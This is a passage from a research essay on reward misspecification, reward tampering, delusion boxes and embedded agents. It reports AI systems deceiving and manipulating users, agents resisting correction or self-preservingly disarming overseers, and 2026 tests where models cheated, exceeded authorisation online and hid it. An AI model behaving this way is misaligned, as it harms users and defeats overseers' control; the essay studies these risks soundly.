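Language models brought the same problem into conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Its developer had already trained it for safety, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds of training on ratings, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four of the settings they tried:

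- **Therapy.** Users described an urge, for example to use drugs or steal, and gave high ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that it had booked the trip, or to talk users out of going.
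- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions through their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

Both kinds of change occur here. In the therapy setting, the conversation ended with the rating, so whether the user went on to take drugs made no difference to the reward. Any harm of that kind would be a by-product of pleasing the user. In the advice setting, the user's action came before a later rating and improved it, so the model gained by changing what the user did. A booking model that persuades a user not to travel has likewise changed the user's preference to one that it can satisfy. (A rating is also the route by which the reward reaches the model, so these cases come close to tampering with the reward itself.)

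Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users rate harmful encouragement highly. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a simplified case where every user either approves or disapproves, good advice for everyone earns 98% approval. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn 100%, and nothing in the reward offsets that small gain.

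Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

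The study's main weakness is that language models played the users. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems likely. But a simulated user who rewards such answers reliably may be easier to learn from than a real one whose ratings are occasional and inconsistent.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a more recent account of a chatbot in production, supports part of their argument. It describes models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue a conversation. The predictions agreed well with the team's main measure of quality but were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the signal rewarded flattery. They tended not to give one to early clarifying questions, so it also favoured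 long answers over asking what the user meant. The team still used the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. This is evidence that real approval signals can be exploited, but not that the chatbot changed anyone's preferences.

### Evidence from real users

The best recent evidence on changes in preferences comes from a study of emotional support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute text conversation, people rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen it. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had asked for a person.

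Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a related effect over time for AI that flatters its users.

These studies establish an effect on people, but they don't establish that the system has an incentive to produce it. A growing preference for AI is a by-product if a developer rewards a model only for the quality of each reply. But if the reward counts how often people return, that preference helps raise the reward, and stronger optimisation would tend to increase it. Users could have much the same experience in either case, at least at first.

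Older social media experiments also found that what people see can affect them on a large scale. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites one in which changes to the Facebook feeds of 689,003 people altered the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment shows that an algorithm learned to cause these effects because they raised its score, and in the first, the researchers chose the changes to the feeds.

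Some preferences also seem to hold steady. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to people who, about 22 months earlier, had described how they wanted an AI to behave. Of 530 participants, 488 (92%) agreed that their old answer still represented their preferences. This is evidence against any general claim that people's preferences are easy to change. But participants saw their old answers before judging them, which may have encouraged agreement. A person's views on how a chatbot should behave could also stay the same while their interest in talking to other people declined.

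### Do ignored variables go to extremes?

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) compared his warning about extreme values to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Whether a variable that the reward ignores goes to an extreme depends on how it is connected to the score.

A variable the reward leaves out goes to an extreme when pushing it further always helps the agent and has little downside. The trout stock, for example, falls to zero when the trout and the plant compete for water. A by-product can also reach an extreme because it rises with output. Even a limited target can lead to extremes if it is high enough. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes an AI that must make 10,000 widgets and does so by dominating the world's widget industry.

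A variable settles at an intermediate value when changing it further would gain nothing or would use up more than it gains. Suppose that the first metre of the dam saves 20 of the plant's 30 lost days, the second saves 8 and the third saves 2. At 1,000 tonnes a day, that adds 20,000, 8,000 and 2,000 tonnes a year. If building and maintaining each metre uses up 5,000 tonnes of production a year, the agent stops at two metres. If it used up none, the agent would build the third metre but have no reason to add a fourth. An intermediate value may still be bad for people. Either dam would flood a footpath one metre above the old summer waterline.

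Whether a variable looks extreme can also depend on how one measures it. Carroll and colleagues' simulation represents a taste as a direction, written as an angle, and no angle is more extreme than another. But users' tastes became unusually tightly clustered under the long-term recommender. An audience's average taste might look ordinary even after the audience has lost most of its variety.

Other variables just drift. Suppose the plant rebuilds its dock 100 times, and each time the work moves a sandbank one metre up or down the shore at random. The sandbank will typically end up about 10 metres from where it began, because most of the moves cancel out. If moving it in one direction made room for larger barges, the same 100 moves could take it 100 metres. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that an algorithm with no incentive to change preferences doesn't thereby have an incentive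 to preserve them.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* adds that the usual mathematics of optimisation lets the optimiser try any value of a variable, whereas in the real world some changes cut off later options. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need may therefore avoid irreversible changes. This could delay an extreme outcome for a long time, but the protection is limited. The essay suggests that an AI might store human DNA and treat the loss of humanity as reversible. One reader replied that learning about the universe could take a good share of the Earth's resources, for example to build a better telescope.

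A variable can also cause harm without reaching an extreme. A lake at 21 degrees is far from freezing or boiling and pleasant for many swimmers, but the trout in this lake would die at that temperature.

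## When the agent and its reward are part of the world

So far, the plant's agent has had no physical location. It observed the lake, chose actions and received rewards, but nothing at the lake could damage it, and its planning used no resources. A real controller runs on a computer in a building by the water. It shares a power supply with the pumps and learns the plant's output from scales that somebody has to maintain. It is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on and its computation takes place in that world.

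### Agents outside and inside their world

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller, observes it only on the screen, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. No controller or screen separates her from it, and her mind is too small to hold an accurate model of it. She can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

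AIXI, the best-known theory of an ideal learning agent, describes an agent like Alexei. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and rewards. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. AIXI can't consider a world that contains itself, because it considers only worlds that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI.

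Even comparing two actions is harder for Emmy. The break-even rule for the lake compares what the agent gets if it takes the water with what it gets if it doesn't. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't take the water, the usual formula for its expected output from taking it divides zero by zero.

*Embedded Agency* also describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It first searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, then takes the $5 if it has proved that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that it will find a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing". That statement is true in formal logic because the agent doesn't take the $10, and an if-then statement with a false premise counts as true. A plant controller is unlikely to choose this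 way, but the example shows that "the agent does whatever scores best" needs more explanation when the agent is part of what it is reasoning about.

### Planning uses energy and gives off heat

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, regions affect one another only through resources, and planning uses none. But if the agent's computer is part of the world, planning alone can change other parts of it. Suppose the computer draws 5 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and the cooling system puts that heat into a lake of a million cubic metres. If none of the heat escaped, the lake would warm by about 0.1 degrees a day, or 3 degrees over a month of planning, even if the agent were planning how best to leave the lake alone.

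*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formally models an agent that is part of its environment. The environment is a computation that also simulates the agent, so each step of the agent's reasoning changes the environment's state.

The energy that planning uses affects what an agent wants. AIXI has unlimited computing power and no use for more. An embedded agent can plan better with more hardware, so energy and matter are valuable to it even when they add nothing directly to output. Minsky's hypothetical AI, which turns the planet into computers to prove a theorem, would have this motive. But an embedded agent may also leave small things alone because finding a use for them would take more energy than the use is worth. If planning took no energy, the agent would find a use for the pebbles on the lake bed if there was one.

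### The delusion box

The plant's reward function counts only tonnes, but the number that reaches the agent also depends on the scales, a cable, the computer that calculates the reward, and the operators who keep all this running. The reward channel is the physical process that measures the world and delivers the reward. The reward function gives no credit for accurate scales or happy operators, but an agent that maximises the number it receives has a reason to control anything that affects that number.

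Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) works out what various agents would do if they could control their own inputs. Each agent gives a program to a "delusion box", which applies it to every observation before the agent receives it. At the plant, the box might be software that intercepts the readings from the scales.

An agent that maximises reward will set the box to deliver the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It does so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to this, and r the average reward it would get without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), where the last part assumes that the agent would earn the full reward if there were no box. It therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

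p > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

The agent uses the box by the time p passes 0.67 if r is 0.5, or 0.91 if r is 0.9. An agent that does its real job well may need to be more certain before it switches, but it still switches once p is high enough.

Ring and Orseau find that two other agents also use the box. An agent whose goal depends on what it observes fakes its observations, and an agent that tries to predict its inputs feeds itself predictable ones. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn little from data it has made up. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it might be no better for the lake, because an agent that wants to learn about every part of its surroundings could be curious about what happens when the lake is empty.

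With a delusion box, the plant's agent would no longer need to produce anything. It could shut down the furnaces and leave the water where it is, as long as nobody could switch it off. Ring and Orseau therefore also consider an agent whose code is inside the environment, where something might change it. In a simplified case, the code either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that receives no reward. A reward maximiser with a delusion box then gets 1 for as long as its code survives and 0 afterwards, so it has the same utility function as an agent whose only aim is to survive.

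The argument is exact only for this case and for an agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly. A survival agent doesn't need tonnes, but it needs electricity, spare parts and some assurance that nobody will interfere. Ring and Orseau mention that an agent with a goal could reach a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. These methods would affect the people by the lake very differently.

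### Two kinds of tampering and their remedies

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways of interfering with a reward channel. In reward function tampering, an agent changes the program that calculates the reward, for example so that each tonne counts as a thousand. In input tampering, it changes the information the program receives, for example by parking a lorry on the scales.

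Their main example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants only diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. The program starts with these values swapped, and the user corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also switch either value by standing on a particular square. A standard agent sets both to 1 and collects everything. In another version, the agent gets the most reward by sticking pictures of diamonds over its own camera until they fill its view.

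The remedy for reward function tampering is to have the agent judge every future by its present reward function. Rewriting the function then gains the agent nothing, because it doesn't use the new one to evaluate the result. But if the agent foresees that a correction will change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues solve this by having the agent plan as if its present reward function would guide all its future actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

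This remedy requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depend on the state of the world, not on the reward function itself. If people could read the reward function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to look more cooperative. Another approach is to treat the user's wishes as a fact that the agent has to discover and can't change. This removes the incentive to alter the goal but leaves an incentive to learn more about it, and Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

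One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on raw readings. An agent that has parked a lorry on the scales knows that output hasn't risen. The remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs, the agent's observations contain enough information about the task, and its model of the world is accurate. On the last condition, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself.

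None of these remedies protects the trout. They keep the reward tied to real tonnes, and an agent rewarded for real tonnes still has its original incentive to drain the lake. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects and the choice of a good reward function to other work.

### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would stay interested in its rewards themselves, even if its designer hoped it would use them only to learn what people really want. A reward is a message about something, such as a good day's output, and the agent can't tell from its data whether its goal is the output or the message. For the plant, the argument goes roughly as follows.

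1. The agent is good enough at forming hypotheses to think of both possibilities: reward depends on tonnes, or it depends on the number the scales send.
2. Its experience fits both, because the scales have always been accurate. No observation can refute the idea that the message is what counts.
3. Nothing in the agent's design gives it a strong bias towards the tonnes hypothesis.
4. The agent sees the value of finding out, and a test is cheap. It can put a lorry on the scales and see whether its reward rises.
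5. Some action available to the agent would give it lasting control of the number.
6. The agent can carry out this action even if people try to stop it.

If the reward channel is an ordinary set of scales, the test will favour the message, because a higher reading produces more reward. The third premise is easier to dispute, since designers might find a way to build in the bias they want. The last two premises depend on what the agent can do, since an agent that controls only one valve can't take over the scales, however well it reasons.

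The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the paper, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. Controlling the scales wouldn't kill anybody by itself, but an agent that controls them can nearly always make success a little more certain, like the agent with ten paperclips. In this case it can use more energy or remove another possible source of interference, and it has reason to do so if the risk is low enough.

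The argument also assumes that the agent pursues reward. In 2022 Alexander Turner, who had led the work on optimal policies and power, objected that trained agents need not pursue it. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the agent, strengthening whatever behaviour came before a high reward. The agent may never think about the number. If the plant's agent never tampered with the scales during training, the algorithm never strengthened that behaviour, and the agent might end up with a settled tendency to run furnaces and no interest in the scales' readings.

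This is a good objection to the assumption that every agent trained with rewards wants rewards. It doesn't apply to AIXI or to Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser, which choose actions by predicting how much reward will follow. It also offers little reassurance if an agent happens to tamper with its reward during training, because training would then reinforce the tampering. And a learned tendency to run furnaces can leave out the lake, just as the reward did.

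### When the categories in the reward change

"Region" and "feature" are categories in a model of the world. The edge of a lake, for example, has no definition in physics. An agent that learns may replace its model with a better one.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies what then happens to the agent's goal. An ontology, in his sense, is the set of states and objects a model uses to describe the world. In one example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new model may have no atoms in it. Its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

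De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and using the old utilities. If φ(s | t) is the probability that new state t corresponds to old state s, the utility of t is

U_new(t) = sum over s of φ(s | t) × U_old(s)

He chooses φ so that each model can predict as accurately as possible what the other predicts. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five places. The method matches the ends of the two corridors and divides the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

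If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of four places, the answer would be less obvious. The same translation would give the fourth of five places a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. These values may be reasonable, but nobody chose them. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculations become impractical for large models.

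The scope of a reward can grow or shrink without anybody rewriting it when the agent changes its model of the world. Suppose the plant's designers had put the volume of the lake in the reward. The agent later learns that the lake and the groundwater around it are one body of water, and it adopts a model that contains only water pressures at thousands of points. "The lake" then has to be translated into the new model's terms. One translation would cover every well in the valley, while another would cover only the water people can see, and the agent could then pump the wells dry as long as it kept the visible lake topped up.

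A reward that depends only on the agent's inputs, as in AIXI, avoids the problem, because the readings from the scales mean the same to the agent whatever it believes about water. De Blanc objects that the signal is only a proxy for changes in the world and that the agent may try to manipulate it. Rewards based on the agent's beliefs have the opposite weakness, because their meaning depends on how the agent's model records those beliefs. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model records 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another records it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models and kept the same reward function, it would start doing the opposite of what it did before. So a designer who ties the reward to the world makes tampering less attractive but has to keep the reward meaningful as the agent learns.

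### An agent that is smaller than its world

An agent like Emmy can't store a complete model of her surroundings, so she may disturb things without knowing it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, an agent deleted its mail server and didn't realise that its owner would lose access too.

An agent's concern for part of the world protects that part less when the agent doesn't know what its actions will do to it. However much an agent values a full lake, that won't affect its decision to dig a well if it doesn't know the well will lower the lake. A stronger agent will usually have a better model of the world, but it will also have to predict the effects of more actions. Checking those effects takes computing power that it could use for production.

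Recent theory doesn't yet predict what a bounded, embedded agent would do to the things its reward omits. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the world it has to predict. They prove that it can fail to learn even a trivial environment, in which each observation copies the agent's last action. The failure requires a specially chosen sequence of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever produce one itself. With a small change to how it calculates probabilities, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment.

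Wyeth and Hutter see more promise in a version that gives the agent access to a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that lets it reason consistently about agents as powerful as itself. But that agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Orseau and Ring have gone furthest towards a fully physical agent. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits in the computation that runs the world, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model assumes enough to be useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that learn about a world containing other agents, but its requirements for such a theory don't cover cases where the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, as happens in tampering and self-repair.

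### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what kind of model could settle whether virtually any goal specification leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it far enough. They call the claim that it does the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, and take no position on whether it is true.

The law is weak because it doesn't specify how far is far enough. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse:

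- For every misspecified goal, some amount of optimisation is dangerous.
- Some amount of optimisation is dangerous for every misspecified goal.

Suppose there were an endless list of goals, and the first became dangerous at optimisation strength 1, the second at strength 2, and so on. Every goal would have its own dangerous strength, but no single strength would be dangerous for all of them. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that a person can also accept a version of the law and remain sceptical about AI risk, because the necessary strength may be out of reach in practice.

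Kovarik and colleagues examine one argument for the law. Its premises are that people can't specify their values perfectly, and that an agent with a misspecified goal has reasons to disrupt the environment people need to survive, because it can use almost anything as a resource. A further premise is that restrictions on a powerful agent will fail by default, because there are so many ways around them. The researchers imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could rub out the chalk, break its own cameras so it can't see the circle, or build a second robot without those orders.

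A model is useful for testing an argument only if it contains whatever the argument is about, though it doesn't have to be accurate. If someone predicts that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't show whether they are right. Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each step of the argument for the law.

| What the model must have | An example without it |
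|---|---|
| The things people care about are not basic elements of the model | A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, an online meeting space whose many parts are inert |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | The boat-racing game in which the program circled targets |
| The agent has a way round restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

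A model needs at least one of four possible ways round restrictions. It might contain other agents that respond flexibly, let the agent copy itself, place every restriction physically inside the world, or contain effects the designer didn't know about. Kovarik and colleagues also require the modeller to have tried to represent the real situation with reasonable accuracy. For a proof, experts must also be able to find near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except the last.

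Kovarik has since conjectured that the law doesn't hold in any model that is both reasonably accurate and simple enough for proofs. If he is right, the lack of a proof that AI is dangerous is poor evidence that it is safe. It isn't evidence of danger either, because the conjecture could be true even if extinction-level failure never happens.

Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, the agent's final state contains nobody if the proxy leaves out the number of living people and that attribute's lower bound is zero. This does not refute the conjecture, because the model treats attributes as basic elements and its assumption about shared resources builds in the conflict between people and the proxy. The Bit Universe has similar gaps, since its agent is outside the world and nothing in that world can resist. These models can show what follows from competition, but not whether people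 would lose that competition in the real world.

A real counterexample would be a model that somebody chose for its accuracy, that met the conditions in the table, and in which one could prove that nearly all goals lead to extinction. Because "reasonably accurate" and "simple enough" have no precise definitions, a defender of the conjecture could always reject a candidate as too crude or too complicated. The conjecture would be easier to test if its defenders fixed the standard of accuracy in advance. Kovarik and colleagues also leave open the option of studying parts of the problem separately, with a manageable model for each. Even if no single model can prove the whole argument, a set of smaller results might support or undermine it.

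The law itself would be in doubt if a model met the conditions but contained many useful, imperfect goals that an agent could pursue to the limit without killing anyone.

### Whether embedding makes an agent more likely to spare things

The main reason to think it does is that the agent depends on its environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents get their resources from their environment and that the environment can damage them. The plant's agent can't make its own processors or repair a transformer, and at present people do both.

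Suppose draining the lake would add a net 40 tonnes a day to the plant's output but would drive away the town's residents, who run the power grid. If the plant, which makes 1,000 tonnes a day, then stood idle for 60 days, the agent would lose 60,000 tonnes. It would need 1,500 days, more than four years, to make up the loss, so it would leave the lake alone if it expected the plant to close before then. If it had machines that could restore the power in three days, it would lose only 3,000 tonnes and make them up in 75 days.

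This protection covers only what the agent needs. It doesn't protect the trout if the engineers would stay even with the trout gone. Needing the engineers also gives the agent a reason to become independent of them, or to make sure they can't leave.

Vulnerability can also make an agent cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes a survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns enough probability to being in such an environment, it never tries the action again. An agent this careful might leave much of the world unexplored. But protecting its code also gives it a reason to disarm anyone who could switch it off, a reason that an agent outside the world wouldn't have.

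Which of these effects is larger probably depends on whether the agent can maintain itself. An agent that relies on human engineers has to keep them alive and willing to work, even if its reward never mentions them. One that can mine, manufacture and make repairs no longer needs them, but it still has a use for hardware, has a reward channel to defend and gives off heat. The ability to maintain itself may therefore matter more to the people by the lake than any further improvement in its planning.

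## What trained systems have done to things their reward left out

The theory so far predicts what an optimiser would do to things outside its reward. The evidence from trained systems comes from small experiments and from the incidents of 2026, and each source has a weakness. In the experiments, researchers write the reward and know exactly what it omits, but they also choose the obstacles the agent meets. In the incidents, AI agents acted in realistic or real surroundings, but hardly anyone outside the companies that trained them knows what reward was used.

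### Boxes, vases and living cells

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) introduced a set of tiny test worlds for reinforcement learning. In the one about side effects, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box but can't pull it, so a box pushed into a corner stays there for good. Leike and colleagues wanted agents to have a general tendency to avoid irreversible changes, because designers can't list every one in advance.

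*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses the same box and adds other worlds, including one with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back, but the agent is then on the other side of the box and can't restore the starting position. In another world, the agent collects coins that disappear when it picks them up, so it can't do its task without making irreversible changes. A tester therefore needs another way to decide which irreversible changes are bad.

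*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test than the earlier gridworlds, which had one side effect per level that happened at once. Its world is a large grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so patterns change even if the agent does nothing. As *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) explains, no cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent. The agent can therefore disrupt a pattern just by walking past it, and the damage may spread long after the agent has gone.

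*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures damage by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent. Comparing the end with the start wouldn't work, because this world changes by itself. The score is roughly how far the cells would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. In one example, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the reward didn't depend on green cells. It learned a route that destroyed them. An agent with an added impact penalty learned to leave them intact.

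This is direct evidence that indifference alone can cause damage. But the test environment had fragile cells placed near the agent's route, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary task has something fragile in its way.

### How the true score turns down

Other experiments measured what happens to the true objective as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the source of the example about longer answers, did this for language models. Gao and colleagues used a large model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its ratings. When they optimised answers against a proxy, the stand-in's ratings rose at first and later fell. For the method of sampling several answers and keeping the one with the best proxy score, the gain in the stand-in's rating followed

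R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's answers, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. By this formula, the gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues found that the same rise and fall occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. Their explanation is geometric. At first, most changes that raise the proxy also raise the true reward. Once the agent reaches a limit on what it can do, it can improve the proxy further only by moving along that limit, which may lower the true reward. The recommender system likewise did no harm until it had used up the spare resources.

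How often the true reward falls depends on which environments and rewards the researchers include, so these rates do not apply directly to rewards that designers write. Thorstad found much the same problem with counting reward functions. The experiments also did not track what happened to any particular feature that a designer left out. They do support the warning that a proxy can look good until more optimisation makes things worse.

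### Holding a quantity steady

Most rewards in these experiments do not penalise excess. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could handle goals where too much is bad. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each through several simple simulations of 100 steps. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and it replied with one or two whole numbers.

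In the first simulation, the model harvested a stock that regrew according to

next stock = (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1, up to a maximum of 20

An agent that takes everything will get one unit per step from then on, but an agent that lets the stock reach 20 can take five per step forever. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock fill up and then take too little. In one trial it repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units even when the stock was at its maximum.

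Both models did well when they had to keep a single quantity near a target despite random disturbances. They did much worse with two quantities, even though neither affected the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then let the second climb until it was 227 above target. In another, it kept increasing the amount it added, usually by five at a time, and the second quantity finished 10,978 above target. The reward scheme did not favour this. Each unit the model added earned 1, but once the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 for every unit of the difference. At step 99 of that trial, it earned 325 and lost 109,840.

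The last simulation resembles the competition for shared resources. The model could divide ten units per step between two objectives, each with diminishing returns, and it lost reward if their totals drifted apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first objective from step 11 onwards, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By the simulation's formula, the last ten units added about 0.9 to the reward. They would have added about 6.3 through the other objective, and by then the imbalance was reducing the reward by 460 per step. Telling the models explicitly to balance the objectives helped but didn't stop the failures.

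Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the models resembled runaway optimisers. They did so in what happened to the neglected quantity, but a strong optimiser of these rewards would have kept both quantities in balance. These models were weak optimisers, and the stated rewards left nothing out. Among other explanations, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model starts to copy the pattern of its own recent actions, which would fit both the repeated harvests and the additions that grew by five.

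The experiment still suggests to designers that mentioning something may not be enough to protect it. A language model told that a quantity matters can act accordingly for 40 steps and then stop doing so. But the study used two small models that are now well out of date, and some trials went well from start to finish. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also picked examples by hand and did not calculate an overall failure rate.

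### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

Recent evidence about stronger models comes mostly from tests of hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model in its cybersecurity evaluations had sometimes tried to cheat, meaning to take an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

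A week later, some of AISI's own test agents acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
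|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

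A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. The difference between 9 of 43 runs and 1 of 35 is therefore based on few independent events, especially since some agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind.

The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI can't yet tell when the main agent understood that it was dealing with the real world.

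### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, that also simulated the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI gave clearer instructions that limited the agents to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

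Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the other models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking suggests that Astra had some grasp of where its authorisation ended, but that didn't reliably stop it from going further.

The percentages count completed attacks, so they measure skill as well as willingness. A weaker model might try just as often and fail. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

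OpenAI's own results show the opposite. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that in one of its tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its new model as better behaved, but its results and the contrary ones could both be correct. How often a model exceeds its authorisation evidently depends heavily on the task, so a 0% rate in one setting doesn't mean a 0% rate in another.

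### The attack on Hugging Face

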